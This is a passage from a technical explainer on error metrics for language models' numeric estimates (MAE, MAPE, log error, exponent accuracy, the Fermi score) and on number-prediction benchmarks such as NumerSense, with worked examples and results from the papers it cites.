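The half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, so ⌊log₁₀ 1,500⌋ = ⌊3.18⌋ = 3. Spithourakis and Riedel (2018), in *Numeracy for Language Models*, used absolute and percentage errors to score models' predictions of numbers in clinical records and scientific papers. Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2020), in *An Empirical Investigation of Contextualized Number Prediction*, defined LMAE and exponent accuracy as above.

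| Score | Better if | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | lower | 12.2 kg | 166.7 kg |
| RMSE | lower | 20.8 kg | 288.7 kg |
| MdAE | lower | 0.45 kg | 0 kg |
| MAPE | lower | 600% | 11% |
| MdAPE | lower | 900% | 0% |
| LMAE | lower | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Exponent accuracy | higher | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| Fermi score | higher | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| MAE@5 | lower | 0.67 | 0.06 |

Model A comes first on MAE and RMSE, and model B on everything else.

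### Absolute error and the largest items

Model A's absolute errors are 0.45 kg, 36 kg and 0 kg, and model B's are 0 kg, 0 kg and 500 kg, so B's whole MAE comes from the car. An estimate of 4 kg for the egg, 80 times its actual weight, would add only 1.3 kg to a model's MAE.

This is sometimes what the tester wants. Someone loading all three items onto a truck needs the total mass, and A's total is 36 kg too high while B's is 500 kg too low. But as a test of everyday knowledge, an MAE over items of such different masses mostly measures how well the model knows the heaviest ones.

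RMSE gives large errors more weight than MAE does, because it squares them before averaging. If all errors are the same size, RMSE equals MAE, so an RMSE many times the MAE means that a few large errors dominate the RMSE. On clinical records, Spithourakis and Riedel's best model by MAE had an MAE of 57 and an RMSE of 999. Its RMSE was only 4% lower than that of a baseline that always gives the median number, but its MAE was 53% lower and its median absolute error 80% lower. RMSE alone could therefore suggest that the model had learned almost nothing.

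The median versions have the opposite fault, because errors on almost half of the items may not affect them, however large those errors are. Model B therefore has a median error of zero even though its estimate of the car's weight is 500 kg too low.

Averaging absolute errors across different units gives a meaningless result. Suppose the tester records the egg in grams, the cat in kilograms and the car in tonnes. Model A's errors become 450, 36 and 0, with a mean of 162, and model B's become 0, 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.17. The estimates are the same as before, but B now scores better by a factor of almost a thousand. A table that reports one MAE for masses, lengths and prices together has the same problem.

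Even when errors are in the same unit, an MAE is hard to interpret without knowing how heavy the objects are. *Learning to Weigh Waste* (2026) reports an MAE of 88 kg for a system that estimates the weight of commercial waste from images, and cites an MAE of 4.76 g for a system that estimates the weight of food. The waste system's MAE is about 18,500 times as large, but its MAPE is only 6.4%.

Dividing a constant answer's error by the model's error removes the unit. For 28 properties of materials, *Atomistic Language Models Understand and Generate Materials* (2026) divides the MAE of always answering with the test set's mean by the model's MAE. A ratio of 1 means the model is no better than the constant, and the paper counts 5 or more as good. In the example, always answering the mean of 501 kg has an MAE of 666 kg, so model A's ratio is 55 and model B's is 4. The car still decides the ranking,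 because both ratios divide the same 666 kg by the model's MAE. The mean is also easy to beat here, since always answering the median, 4 kg, gives a ratio of 1.3 without any knowledge of the individual objects.

### Percentage error and low guesses

MAPE divides each error by the reference answer, so a 10% error in the mass of an egg counts as much as a 10% error in the mass of a car. Its main fault is that it penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. A positive estimate that is too low is always less than 100% off, but one that is too high can be off by any percentage. If the reference mass of an egg is 0.05 kg, an estimate of 0.5 kg is 900% off, while an estimate of 0.005 kg, also wrong by a factor of ten, is only 90% off.

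A model can therefore get a fairly good MAPE by always guessing low. A model that answered 1 gram for the egg, the cat and the car would have a MAPE of 99%, far better than model A's 600%, although A is right about the car and much closer on the cat. In Spithourakis and Riedel's tests on clinical records, a baseline that always predicted the median had a MAPE of 426%, better than all but one of their seven models. Yet all seven had a lower median percentage error than the baseline, 14–25% compared with 52%.

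Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) can favor low guesses. To check for this, a tester can calculate the MAPE of giving the same very small positive number as every answer, which is about 100%. A model with a MAPE above 100% did worse than that. A model with a low MAPE may also have learned to guess low, so the tester can check whether most of its estimates are below the reference answers.

Percentage error also causes problems when reference values are small. *Gen2Physics* (2026), which estimates objects' masses from images, had a worse percentage error than an earlier system but a better score on a measure based on ratios. The paper attributes this to light objects, for which a small absolute error is a large percentage error. Using the median percentage error reduces the influence of a few huge values, but an underestimate still counts for less than an overestimate by the same factor.

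The ratio measure avoids the asymmetry. It takes the smaller of x/y and y/x, so an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low both score 0.1, and a perfect estimate scores 1. Model A averages 0.40 and model B 0.89. *PhysQuantAgent* (2026) uses it for mass because it penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. But the measure hardly separates very bad estimates from each other. An estimate a thousand times too high scores 0.001, only about 0.1 less than one ten times too high.

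### Reading a log error as a factor

LMAE also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, and it increases steadily with the size of the error. Raising 10 to the power of the LMAE gives the typical factor by which answers are off.

| LMAE | Typical factor |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 |

Model A's mean logarithmic error of 0.67 corresponds to a typical error of a factor of 4.6, and model B's 0.06 to a factor of 1.15. Individual estimates can be further off or closer than this average. Two of A's estimates are off by a factor of ten and the third is exact.

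Changing the unit doesn't affect LMAE, provided the tester converts both numbers. The tester can therefore average the errors for masses, lengths and durations together, though a separate figure for each is more informative.

LMAE ignores the direction of the errors. The mean signed error, which is the mean of log₁₀ x − log₁₀ y, shows whether a model tends to guess high or low. It is +0.67 for model A and −0.06 for model B. The tester needs both measures because a model that is ten times too high on half of the items and ten times too low on the rest has a mean signed error of 0 but an LMAE of 1.

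A plot of the signed log errors can also reveal unit mistakes. If a program reads grams as kilograms, the error is +3.00. Reading pounds as kilograms gives +0.34, and reading seconds as minutes gives +1.78. A cluster of errors at one of these values suggests that the model's estimates were accurate but their units were misread.

### Checking only the power of ten

Exponent accuracy is easy to explain, but it has a sharp boundary at every power of ten. If the reference answer is 1,000, an estimate of 990 counts as wrong because its exponent is 2, while 9,900 counts as right because its exponent is 3. Their log errors are 0.004 and 0.996, respectively.

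The boundaries also depend on the unit. An estimate of 8 kg for a 4 kg cat has the right exponent, but converting to pounds gives an estimate of 17.6 and a reference answer of 8.8, so the exponent is wrong.

If the reference answers are spread evenly on a log scale, the probability that an estimate has the wrong exponent equals the size of its base-10 log error, as long as that error is less than 1. A model that always overestimates by a factor of two has a log error of about 0.30, so it would get the exponent wrong on about 30% of items. Its exponent accuracy would be about 70%, the same as that of a model that answers 70% of items exactly and gives answers a million times too large on the other 30%.

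Two models with the same exponent accuracy can also differ in how close they get within the right power of ten. One method that Thawani and colleagues tested on financial news predicted only the power of ten and always used 5 as the leading digit. Its exponent accuracy was 74.4%, against 74.6% for a method that predicted the whole number. But its LMAE was 0.65 against 0.50, which means it was typically off by a factor of 4.5 rather than 3.2. Of the models Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested on scientific papers, the one with the highest exponent accuracy had a slightly worse LMAE than two others.

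A tester can avoid the boundaries between powers of ten by counting estimates with a log error of at most 0.5, which means within a factor of about 3.2. With a reference answer of 1,000, this accepts 990 and rejects 9,900. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, define "correct to the order of magnitude" this way. Some tasks may require a stricter limit. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) counts size estimates within 10% of the true value, and repeats the count for tolerances from 0 to 50% to check that the ranking of the models doesn't depend on the tolerance.

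Exponent accuracy is the natural choice when the reference answers are only powers of ten, as in a set of Science Olympiad questions that Fortuna and Bertalanič used. If the key gives 10⁴ for a true value of 70,000, an estimate of exactly 70,000 has a log error of 0.85. Log errors measured against such a key make every model look biased upwards.

Programs can also calculate exponents wrongly for numbers below 1. The logarithm of 0.05 is −1.30, which rounds down to −2, but some functions cut off the decimals and return −1. All values between 0.1 and 10 then get exponent 0, so an estimate of 0.5 kg for a 4 kg cat counts as correct. Scoring this pair shows whether a program has the fault.

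### The Fermi score and capped errors

Science Olympiads give full points for an estimate in the right order of magnitude and deduct a third of the points for each order it is off. Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, turned this rule into the continuous Fermi score. An exact answer scores 1, an error of one order of magnitude scores 0.67, and an error of three or more orders scores 0. Model A's estimates score 0.67, 0.67 and 1, and model B's score 1, 1 and 0.94.

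The Fermi score caps the log error at 3 orders of magnitude and converts it to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is an exact answer. An average score of s means an average capped error of 3 × (1 − s), so 0.78 corresponds to 0.66 orders of magnitude. Kalyan and colleagues found that answering 1,000 to every one of their questions scored 0.22, which corresponds to 2.34 orders. The average uncapped error is at least that large, because the score counts every error above 3 as 3.

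They converted all answers to standard units before scoring. Without this step, a program could read an estimate of 4,000 g as 4,000 kg, an error of exactly three orders of magnitude, which scores 0.

Fortuna and Bertalanič gave Fermi questions to 15 open models and capped the log error at 5 so that a few extreme answers would not dominate. Without the cap, the median log error across all answers was 1.86 (a factor of about 72), the mean was 3.65 (a factor of about 4,500), and the largest was 142 orders of magnitude. In a set of 529 questions, one error that large adds 0.27 to a model's LMAE, the same as making every estimate almost twice as inaccurate. With the cap, it adds less than 0.01. An error of 142 orders probably reflects how the model wrote the number more than what it knows.

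A cap also makes it easy to score missing answers, because the tester can count each one as the maximum error. MAE and LMAE have no obvious penalty for a missing answer. If the tester leaves out an item whenever a model replies "it depends", the model can improve its average by declining hard questions. Kalyan and colleagues similarly gave zero credit when a model wrote a calculation that wouldn't run.

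A capped score can't separate bad answers from terrible ones. On the Fermi score, a model that is always off by four orders of magnitude gets the same 0 as one that is always off by ten orders. The tester should choose the cap before seeing the results and report how many errors exceed it. Fortuna and Bertalanič also report the share of answers more than 100 times too high or too low, which is easier to interpret than an average.

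### Zeros, negative numbers and temperatures

Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, and MAPE is undefined when the reference answer is zero. Scoring programs handle these cases differently. One may return an infinite average, while another skips the item without warning, so a model that answers "0 kg" avoids a penalty. A tester can catch this skipping by checking that every model has the same number of scored items.

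For counts, a common remedy is to add one to both numbers before taking the logarithm. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) does this when it compares models' predictions with the number of people who completed particular courses of study, because the true number was zero in 209 of 608 cases. Adding one is risky for measurements because it makes the score depend on the unit again. Model A's error on the egg changes from 1 to log₁₀ (1.5 / 1.05), or 0.15, with masses in kilograms, but to log₁₀ (501 / 51), or 0.99, with masses in grams.

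Percentage and logarithmic errors are unsuitable for temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, even positive ones, because zero on these scales is an arbitrary point. If a winter day is 1 °C and the model estimates 10 °C, the percentage error is 900% in Celsius but about 48% in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 33.8 °F and 50 °F.

| Scale | True value | Estimate | Percentage error | Log error |
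|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 1 | 10 | 900% | 1.00 |
| Fahrenheit | 33.8 | 50 | 48% | 0.17 |
| Kelvin | 274.15 | 283.15 | 3% | 0.01 |

Kelvin starts at a true zero, but ratios in kelvin are not useful here because everyday weather temperatures all give ratios close to 1. The useful figure is the absolute error of 9 °C. Absolute error also suits calendar years, since an estimate of 1900 for an event in 2000 is only 5% off despite being wrong by a century. Clock times should be scored by the difference in minutes, with 23:00 and 01:00 treated as two hours apart rather than 22.

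### Which answer each score rewards

The choice of score also affects which number a well-informed person should give. Someone unsure of a quantity may consider several values possible but has to give a single answer. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) showed that different scores reward different ways of summarising those values.

Suppose the values 1, 10 and 100 are equally likely. The table gives the expected result of four possible answers.

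| Answer | MAE | RMSE | MAPE | LMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 57 | 63% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 33 | 52 | 330% | 0.67 |
| 37 | 42 | 45 | 1,311% | 0.86 |
| 100 | 63 | 77 | 3,600% | 1.00 |

The best answer is 10 under MAE and LMAE, because the median minimizes both. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the values, so the middle one stays in the middle. The mean minimizes squared error, so the best answer under that score is 111 / 3, or 37.

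Under MAPE the best answer is 1. Gneiting showed that the best answer under MAPE is a weighted median, where each possible value has a weight of one divided by its size. Here the weights are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, so the value 1 has 90% of the total weight and is the weighted median. Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, call this kind of median "rather exotic", and Gneiting warns that MAPE tends to favor "severe underforecasts".

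Gneiting's simulation shows how misleading a mismatch between the forecast and the error measure can be. It compares three forecasters of a volatile asset over 100,000 days. One knows the process that generates the values and always gives the true mean. A "pessimist" always answers 0.05, and an "optimist" always answers 5. The pessimist had the lowest MAE, at 0.96 against the informed forecaster's 0.97, and by far the lowest MAPE. When Gneiting divided the error by the forecast instead of the true value, the optimist had the lowest error. The informed forecaster came first only on squared error, which is minimized on average by forecasting the mean.

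The informed forecaster matched or beat everyone else on all four scores when they instead gave the best answer for each one, which for MAPE was 0.0000000001 every day.

The summaries are further apart when the person is more uncertain. Suppose their belief is a bell curve on a log scale, with about two-thirds of it within a factor of two of the median. The mean is then 27% above the median, and the best answer under MAPE is 38% below it. If two-thirds lies only within a factor of ten, the mean is 14 times the median and the best answer under MAPE is about a two-hundredth of the median. The choice of error measure therefore matters little for the mass of an egg but a great deal for a hard Fermi question.

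"How much does a dog weigh?" doesn't specify which summary to give, such as a mean or a median. One model may give the median and another the mean, and a score can then favour one of them because of how it interpreted the question. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters the score in advance or naming the summary they should give. For an LMAE test, the question could ask for a value that the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. The reference answer also needs a definition, since the mean house price, for example, is usually higher than the median.

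Capping can also change the best answer. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to 1, 30% to 10⁴ and 30% to 10⁸. The median is 10⁴, but the Fermi score gives no credit for an answer four orders of magnitude away, so answering 1 has an expected score of 0.4 and answering 10⁴ only 0.3. When beliefs are this spread out, the Fermi score rewards giving the most likely value. Exponent accuracy likewise rewards giving the most likely power of ten.

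Each score needs its own trivial baseline. On financial news, Thawani and colleagues tried three constant answers taken from the training data. The median had the best LMAE, at 1.88, but an exponent accuracy of only 5.5%. The most common number had an exponent accuracy of 24.2%. The mean did badly on both scores, with an LMAE of 7.69, because a few enormous numbers pulled it up. A model with an exponent accuracy of 20% would beat the median but do worse than always giving the most common number.

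### Different formulas under the same name

Some papers use logarithms with a base other than 10. *Physical Property Understanding from Language-Embedded Feature Fields* (2024) and *PAVAS* (2025) both define a log error for objects' masses using natural logarithms. *VoMP* (2025) uses the same score, called absolute log difference error (ALDE), but its formula has only "log", with no base given. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* uses base 2.

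A natural-log error is 2.30 times the base-10 error, and a base-2 error is 3.32 times the base-10 error. Model A's LMAE of 0.67 would be 1.54 in natural logarithms and 2.21 in base 2. If a paper averages squared log errors, these factors become 5.3 and 11.

*Learning to Weigh Waste* quotes a log error of 0.470 for an older system called image2mass. This would mean that the system's estimates were typically off by a factor of 3.0 if the logarithm is base 10, or 1.6 if it is natural. The factor is probably 1.6, because *Physical Property Understanding from Language-Embedded Feature Fields* uses natural logarithms and attributes its metrics to the image2mass work.

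A tester can find out which logarithm base a scoring program uses by giving it an estimate ten times the reference answer. The program should return an error of 1 for base 10, 2.30 for natural logarithms and 3.32 for base 2. If a paper has no code, one worked example with the estimate, the reference answer and the resulting error is enough to identify the base.

Other names are unreliable too. The ratio measure that gives 1 for a perfect estimate is usually called "min ratio error" or MnRE, although higher is better. *Accelerating Physical Property Reasoning for Augmented Visual Cognition* (2025) expands MnRE as "Mean Relative Error" and describes lower values of MnRE and higher values of ALDE as better. Both descriptions reverse the definitions in the work it follows, so a reader who relied on them would rank the systems backwards. "Relative error" is also ambiguous, because Gneiting divides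 the error by the estimate, while many people divide it by the true value. If the true value is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100, the best answer is 1 when dividing by the true value and 100 when dividing by the estimate.

### Choosing a score

| Task | Suitable main score |
|---|---|
| Exact counts, such as the legs of an ant | Share of answers exactly right |
| Masses, lengths, prices or durations of very different things | LMAE |
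| Fermi questions and other tests with extreme errors | Fermi score or capped log error |
| Temperatures, dates and clock times | MAE in degrees, years or minutes |
| Amounts in one unit that someone will add up | MAE, or RMSE if large errors are especially costly |
| Reference answers that give only a power of ten | Exponent accuracy |
| Estimates that must meet a fixed tolerance | Share within that tolerance |

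Correlation between estimates and reference answers is not one of these measures of error. Held and Meyer point out that predictions that are always twice the true values correlate perfectly with them.

LMAE is a sensible main score for most tests of everyday measurements, but it helps to report other scores too, because a single average leaves out information. The median log error shows whether a few items dominate the average, the mean signed error shows whether a model tends to guess high or low, and the share of estimates within a factor of two is easy to picture. When two of these scores rank the models differently, the items responsible are usually easy to find. In the example, a list of errors by item shows that model A's lead on MAE comes from one car.

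Gneiting supports using several scores if they all reward the summary the question asked for. LMAE and MAE both reward the median, so a tester can report them together for items in one unit. Adding MAPE would penalise a model for giving the median as instructed, because the best answer under MAPE is usually lower. The tester should also name the main score before running the models, because with nine scores to choose from, even a weak model has a fair chance of coming first on one.

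## Asking for a number missing from a sentence

A tester can also hide a number in a sentence and have the model fill the gap. NumerSense hides small exact counts, such as the number of legs on a bird. Other tests hide prices, dates and measurements in news articles, scientific papers and Wikipedia. Their scores are harder to interpret because a model can predict many of these numbers just by being familiar with that kind of text.

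### How Lin and colleagues built NumerSense

*Birds have four legs?!* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) takes its sentences from Open Mind Common Sense, a collection of commonsense statements. The researchers extracted every sentence that contained at least one of 12 number words ("no" and the words from "zero" to "ten"). Some of these sentences were false or misspelt, and others required no knowledge of numbers, so the researchers edited them by hand, had graduate students check them in two rounds, and kept the 1,131 that every annotator accepted.

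| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 35.2% | A bicycle has two tires. |
| Biology | 13.5% | Ants have six legs. |
| Geometry | 11.7% | A cube has six faces. |
| Math | 7.3% | I will be ten next year, as I am nine now. |
| Units | 6.3% | There are seven days in a week. |
| Physics | 5.7% | Water will freeze at zero degrees centigrade. |
| Geography | 2.9% | The world contains seven continents. |
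| Other | 17.5% | There are no princes in the United States. |

Objects and biology, the two categories closest to counting the parts of everyday things, make up only 49% of the sentences. The math example requires only addition. Testers measuring numeric commonsense should therefore report the score for each category.

Lin and colleagues also added adjectives to the sentences, for example "round" before "wheels". They took candidate adjectives from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and human annotators chose or edited them so that the sentences stayed true and natural. These 2,014 variants bring the full set to 3,145 sentences.

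### Ranking twelve number words

The scorer ranks only the 12 number words, by the probability a masked model gives each one for the gap. Hit@k is the share of sentences for which the correct word is among the top k. If a model ranks "four" first and "two" second for "A bird usually has … legs", the sentence counts as a miss for hit@1 and a hit for hit@2 and hit@3.

A random ranking has an expected hit@1 of 8% and hit@3 of 25%. A fixed ranking can do much better, because some number words are more common than others. For example, a model that always ranks "four", "two" and "three" highest would get a hit@3 on any sentence about the legs of a dog, a bird or a three-legged stool. Lin and colleagues don't report this kind of baseline, but a tester can compute one by ranking the 12 words by how often each is the reference answer and scoring that ranking on every sentence.

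The list also contains two words for the same number, "no" and "zero". "There are zero princes in the United States" is as true as the sentence with "no", but a scorer that requires the exact word will mark it wrong. A tester can measure the effect by counting how often a model ranks one of the two words first when the reference answer is the other. Treating them as one answer removes the problem.

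### Results from 2020

All the models in this table are long outdated.

| Model | Core, hit@1 | Core, hit@3 | All 3,145, hit@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.9% | 67.5% | 24.7% |
| BERT-Large | 37.6% | 76.8% | 27.2% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 45.9% | 80.0% | 35.7% |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 50.0% | 74.9% | 43.6% |
| RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned | 54.1% | 79.2% | 47.5% |
| People, no outside information | 89.7% | – | 88.3% |
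| People with Wikipedia | 96.3% | – | 93.7% |

Lin and colleagues collected 10,492 similar sentences from another source for fine-tuning. Training on them raised RoBERTa-Large's hit@1 by 8 points but slightly lowered its hit@3. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have helped the model choose among its top candidates, but not to find right answers it had ranked fourth or lower.

The last column understates the effect of the adjectives, because more than a third of its sentences are the unchanged core ones. RoBERTa-Large scored 45.9% on the core sentences and 35.7% overall, which implies about 30% on the sentences with an added adjective, a fall of 16 points. The fine-tuned version falls by about 10 points. In one sentence, BERT correctly ranked "four" first but switched to "two" when the researchers inserted "round". A tester can measure this effect directly by comparing each sentence with its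 variants and counting how often the top answer changes.

To get the human scores, two groups of three people filled in 300 sentences, and the researchers took each group's majority answer. Without outside information, people missed about one sentence in ten, so those sentences may not be common knowledge. Even with Wikipedia, people missed 3.7%, perhaps because of carelessness or doubtful reference answers. A model that scores well above 90% on the core is therefore probably showing more than numeric commonsense.

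### Four legs, whatever the noun

To find out what the models relied on, Lin and colleagues put 1,000 random words into "a [x] usually has … legs" and averaged the probabilities each model gave to the missing number. BERT-Large gave "four" 39.3%, "two" 18.3% and "three" 10.1%. RoBERTa-Large gave the same three words 20.8%, 9.0% and 8.1%. Both models also gave the highest probability to "four" for wheels and "two" for sides.

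Lin and colleagues concluded that RoBERTa was less biased than BERT because it gave the favoured answers lower probabilities. But the probabilities cover the whole vocabulary, and RoBERTa may have given more of the total to words that aren't numbers. RoBERTa gave "four" 2.3 times the probability of "two", and BERT gave it 2.1 times. When only number words count, as in NumerSense, the two models favoured "four" over "two" about equally.

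"Four" is a sensible guess when the noun gives no information, but BERT-Large also gave this answer for birds. A correct answer for a dog is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, because the model would probably have said "four" anyway. A tester can avoid this by grouping nouns with different answers, such as a bird, a dog, an ant and a spider, and giving credit only if the model gets the whole group right, so that a model that always answers "four" scores zero.

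### Later models

The official leaderboard, kept by USC INK Lab, ends in September 2021. Its highest score, 79.2% on the core, comes from *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021). In this method, GPT-3 writes up to 20 statements for each sentence, and another model, T5-11B, fills the gap given each statement in turn. The final answer is the one that gets the highest probability with any statement, or with none. One of the examples used to show GPT-3 what to write pairs a sentence about a penguin's wings with the statement that birds have two wings and a penguin is a bird.

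T5-11B alone scored 70.2% on the core. Adding sentences retrieved from Wikipedia and a collection of general facts raised the score by only 0.2 points, while adding GPT-3's statements raised it by 9, so the 79.2% is a joint score for two models. On the development questions, the combination scored 78.0%, compared with 67.5% for T5-11B alone and 60.5% for GPT-3 alone with worked examples.

*Vera* (2023), which presents a model for checking commonsense statements, tested later OpenAI models on the 200 development questions. GPT-3.5 scored 66.5%, ChatGPT 47.5% and GPT-4 69.0%. The researchers wrote each candidate number into the sentence and asked whether the statement was correct. For GPT-3.5 they could compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", but the two chat models returned only the word. If a chat model answered "yes" to several candidates, the researchers picked one of them at random,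 so a model that accepted three candidates, including the right one, had a one-in-three chance of scoring. Such ties are likely with counts, because an animal with four legs also literally has two legs. The paper warns that the method may underestimate both chat models. A tester can detect the problem by counting the "yes" answers per question and avoid it by asking for the number directly.

*Can Large Language Models put 2 and 2 together?* (Panas, Seth and Belle, 2024) introduced 280 new items about the parts of nine subjects. Many of the right answers were zero, such as the number of wheels on a sparrow. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trouble with zero, probably because of reporting bias again, since people rarely write down what a thing lacks. GPT-3.5 often gave the number that defines the subject. For most parts it was asked about, it answered one for a unicycle, two for a bicycle and three for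 a tricycle.

Prompt wording also mattered. In a follow-up test that weighted each fact by how often it occurred, GPT-3.5 scored 52% and 61% with two zero-shot prompts and 84% with one worked example. GPT-4 scored between 81% and 87% with all three prompts. GPT-3.5's low scores therefore don't show that it lacked the facts. About a third of the time, it filled the gap for a sparrow's ears with "small", which fits the sentence but isn't a number. Always giving the most common answer, presumably zero, scored 46%.

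There seem to be no published NumerSense scores for models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from models that handle images. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found that when a picture showed an animal with an altered number of legs, models tended to give the usual number. *CounterCount* (2026) reports a similar gap between ordinary and altered pictures. Replacing the animal's name in the question with a general word, such as "parrot" with "animal", made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the animal from the picture. The models misread the altered pictures, but their wrong answers suggest that they know the usual count. The claim that language models think birds have four legs is therefore probably out of date.

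The NumerSense sentences have been public since 2020, so current models may have seen them in training. *Vera* lists the dataset among the training data of Flan-T5, one of the models it tested.

### Perplexity when vocabularies differ

Numbers in running text range far beyond ten, so a tester can't list every possible answer. One solution is to score the probability that the model gives to the original number. The usual measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability of each correct word or number. A model that gave every correct answer a probability of 1/6, the chance of guessing the roll of a fair die, would have a perplexity of 6.

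Spithourakis and Riedel showed why this can mislead. Some of their models had a fixed vocabulary of numbers and represented all others by a single "unknown number" symbol. Such a model gets credit for predicting the symbol, even though that prediction doesn't specify a number. In a text made up entirely of unknown words, a model that always predicts "unknown" would have a perfect perplexity of 1.

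Adjusted perplexity removes this advantage by dividing the probability of the unknown symbol by the number of different items it stands for. Suppose the symbol stands for 1,000 different numbers and model A gives it a probability of 0.5. The adjusted probability is 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.0005. Model B, which writes numbers digit by digit, gives the right number a probability of 0.01, so it now scores better than model A.

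| | Probability | Perplexity | Adjusted probability | Adjusted perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 2 | 0.0005 | 2,000 |
| Model B | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 100 |

Spithourakis and Riedel's results for numbers in clinical records show the same reversal. A model with a fixed vocabulary had a perplexity of 12 and an adjusted perplexity of 58,444. A model that used a mixture of bell curves on the number line could write any number, so it scored 226 on both measures.

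Another of their models first decided whether a word or a number came next. It had a perplexity of 12 and an adjusted perplexity of 496, and the researchers counted the adjusted figure as an improvement of two orders of magnitude over the fixed-vocabulary model. But the two models had almost identical ordinary perplexities, so nearly all of the improvement came from a smaller penalty for unknown numbers. That penalty depends only on how many different numbers are unknown and how often they occur, so the models must have had different sets of unknown numbers. A tester should report each model's ordinary perplexity and penalty alongside its adjusted perplexity.

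Current models can build any number from pieces, so they have no unknown numbers, but their perplexities can still be misleading. If a model splits 799 into "79" and "9" and gives each piece a probability of 0.1, its perplexity is 10 per piece but 100 per number. A fair comparison uses the perplexity per number, which is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of each number's pieces and averaging over whole numbers.

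Adjusted perplexity also doesn't measure how close a prediction is to the true number. On scientific papers, the mixture model had a worse adjusted perplexity than the digit-by-digit model (683 against 520) but a lower median absolute error (2.1 against 3.0). An error measure is more useful for everyday measurements, where a close estimate is usually good enough.

### Numbers in financial news and scientific papers

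Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick fine-tuned models to predict a hidden number from the text on both sides of it, a task called masked number prediction. They used about 306,000 financial news articles and 24,000 scientific papers, and made a separate test with only the dollar amounts from the news. They converted phrases such as "thirty million" to plain numbers and kept only values from 1 to 10¹⁶.

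Their main question was what kind of probability distribution a model should use for the missing number. They tried four:

- The log-Laplace distribution has a single sharp peak on a logarithmic scale.
- The flow distribution also has one peak, but the model can shift and stretch the scale for each sentence.
- The Gaussian mixture has up to 255 bell curves. The researchers fitted these to all the training numbers in advance, and the model only decides how much weight each one gets.
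- The discrete exponent distribution, or DExp, first gives each power of ten a probability and then predicts the leading digits.

The table shows the exponent accuracy (E-Acc) and LMAE with BERT as the model that reads the text.

| Distribution | News E-Acc | News LMAE | Dollars E-Acc | Dollars LMAE | Papers E-Acc | Papers LMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-Laplace | 64.9% | 0.57 | 43.6% | 1.04 | 78.2% | 0.37 |
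| Flow | 65.5% | 0.57 | 39.3% | 1.11 | 77.6% | 0.37 |
| Gaussian mixture | 21.3% | 1.18 | – | – | – | – |
| DExp | 74.6% | 0.50 | 56.9% | 0.91 | 81.0% | 0.39 |

DExp did best on both measures for the news and the dollar amounts. A sum in a news article may be a share price of a few dollars or a profit of several million. DExp can assign a high probability to both and a low probability to the amounts in between, which a distribution with one peak can't do. Even so, DExp's LMAE shows that its answers were typically off by a factor of 8 for dollar amounts, compared with about 3 for all numbers in the news.

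Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick also tested whether the models could tell true numbers from false ones, which can reveal differences that don't show up in a model's single best guess. Their score, AUC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen true number above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. With DExp, BERT scored 0.86 when the false numbers came from elsewhere in the training data, and 0.83 when they were true numbers with a typing error, such as an extra digit. With the log-Laplace distribution, it scored only 0.69 and 0.56, respectively.

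### Tokens for ranges on the number line

Thawani and colleagues found in 2023 that a much simpler change works almost as well as DExp. They added new tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to BERT's vocabulary, each standing for a range of numbers, such as 10 to 100. The model picks a range, and the program turns it into a single number by always using the same leading digits. They tried 5, which turns the range 10 to 100 into 50, and √10 (about 3.16), which turns it into about 31.6, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale.

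| Method | News E-Acc | News LMAE | Dollars E-Acc | Dollars LMAE | Papers E-Acc | Papers LMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the median | 5.5% | 1.88 | 10.6% | 2.66 | 49.5% | 0.83 |
| Always the commonest number | 24.2% | 2.02 | 8.1% | 6.30 | 49.5% | 1.00 |
| Ordinary word pieces | 63.6% | 0.68 | 29.1% | 1.36 | 68.0% | 0.68 |
| Range tokens, 5 | 74.4% | 0.65 | 57.1% | 0.93 | 81.2% | 0.51 |
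| Range tokens, √10 | 73.7% | 0.60 | 57.0% | 0.92 | 81.3% | 0.44 |
| DExp | 74.6% | 0.50 | 57.5% | 0.89 | 81.2% | 0.39 |

The range tokens roughly match DExp on exponent accuracy but are slightly worse on LMAE, because their leading digits are fixed. If the true values are spread evenly over a range on a log scale, a model that picks the right range and answers √10 times its lower end has an average log error of 0.25. The comparison still suggests that most of DExp's advantage over ordinary word pieces comes from treating the power of ten as a single choice. NumBERT's scientific notation also separates the power of ten, but when Thawani and colleagues tried a similar notation, it helped only on scientific papers.

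On scientific papers, one constant answer has the right power of ten half the time, because half of the hidden numbers are below 10. An exponent accuracy of 81% is therefore much less impressive there than on the news. Many of the numbers in the news are years. Thawani and colleagues found that the leading digits cluster around 2 and attributed this to years since 2000. A model that has learned to put a recent year after "in" or "since" can get many of these items right, so a tester should remove years or score them separately.

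### Hiding the unit as well

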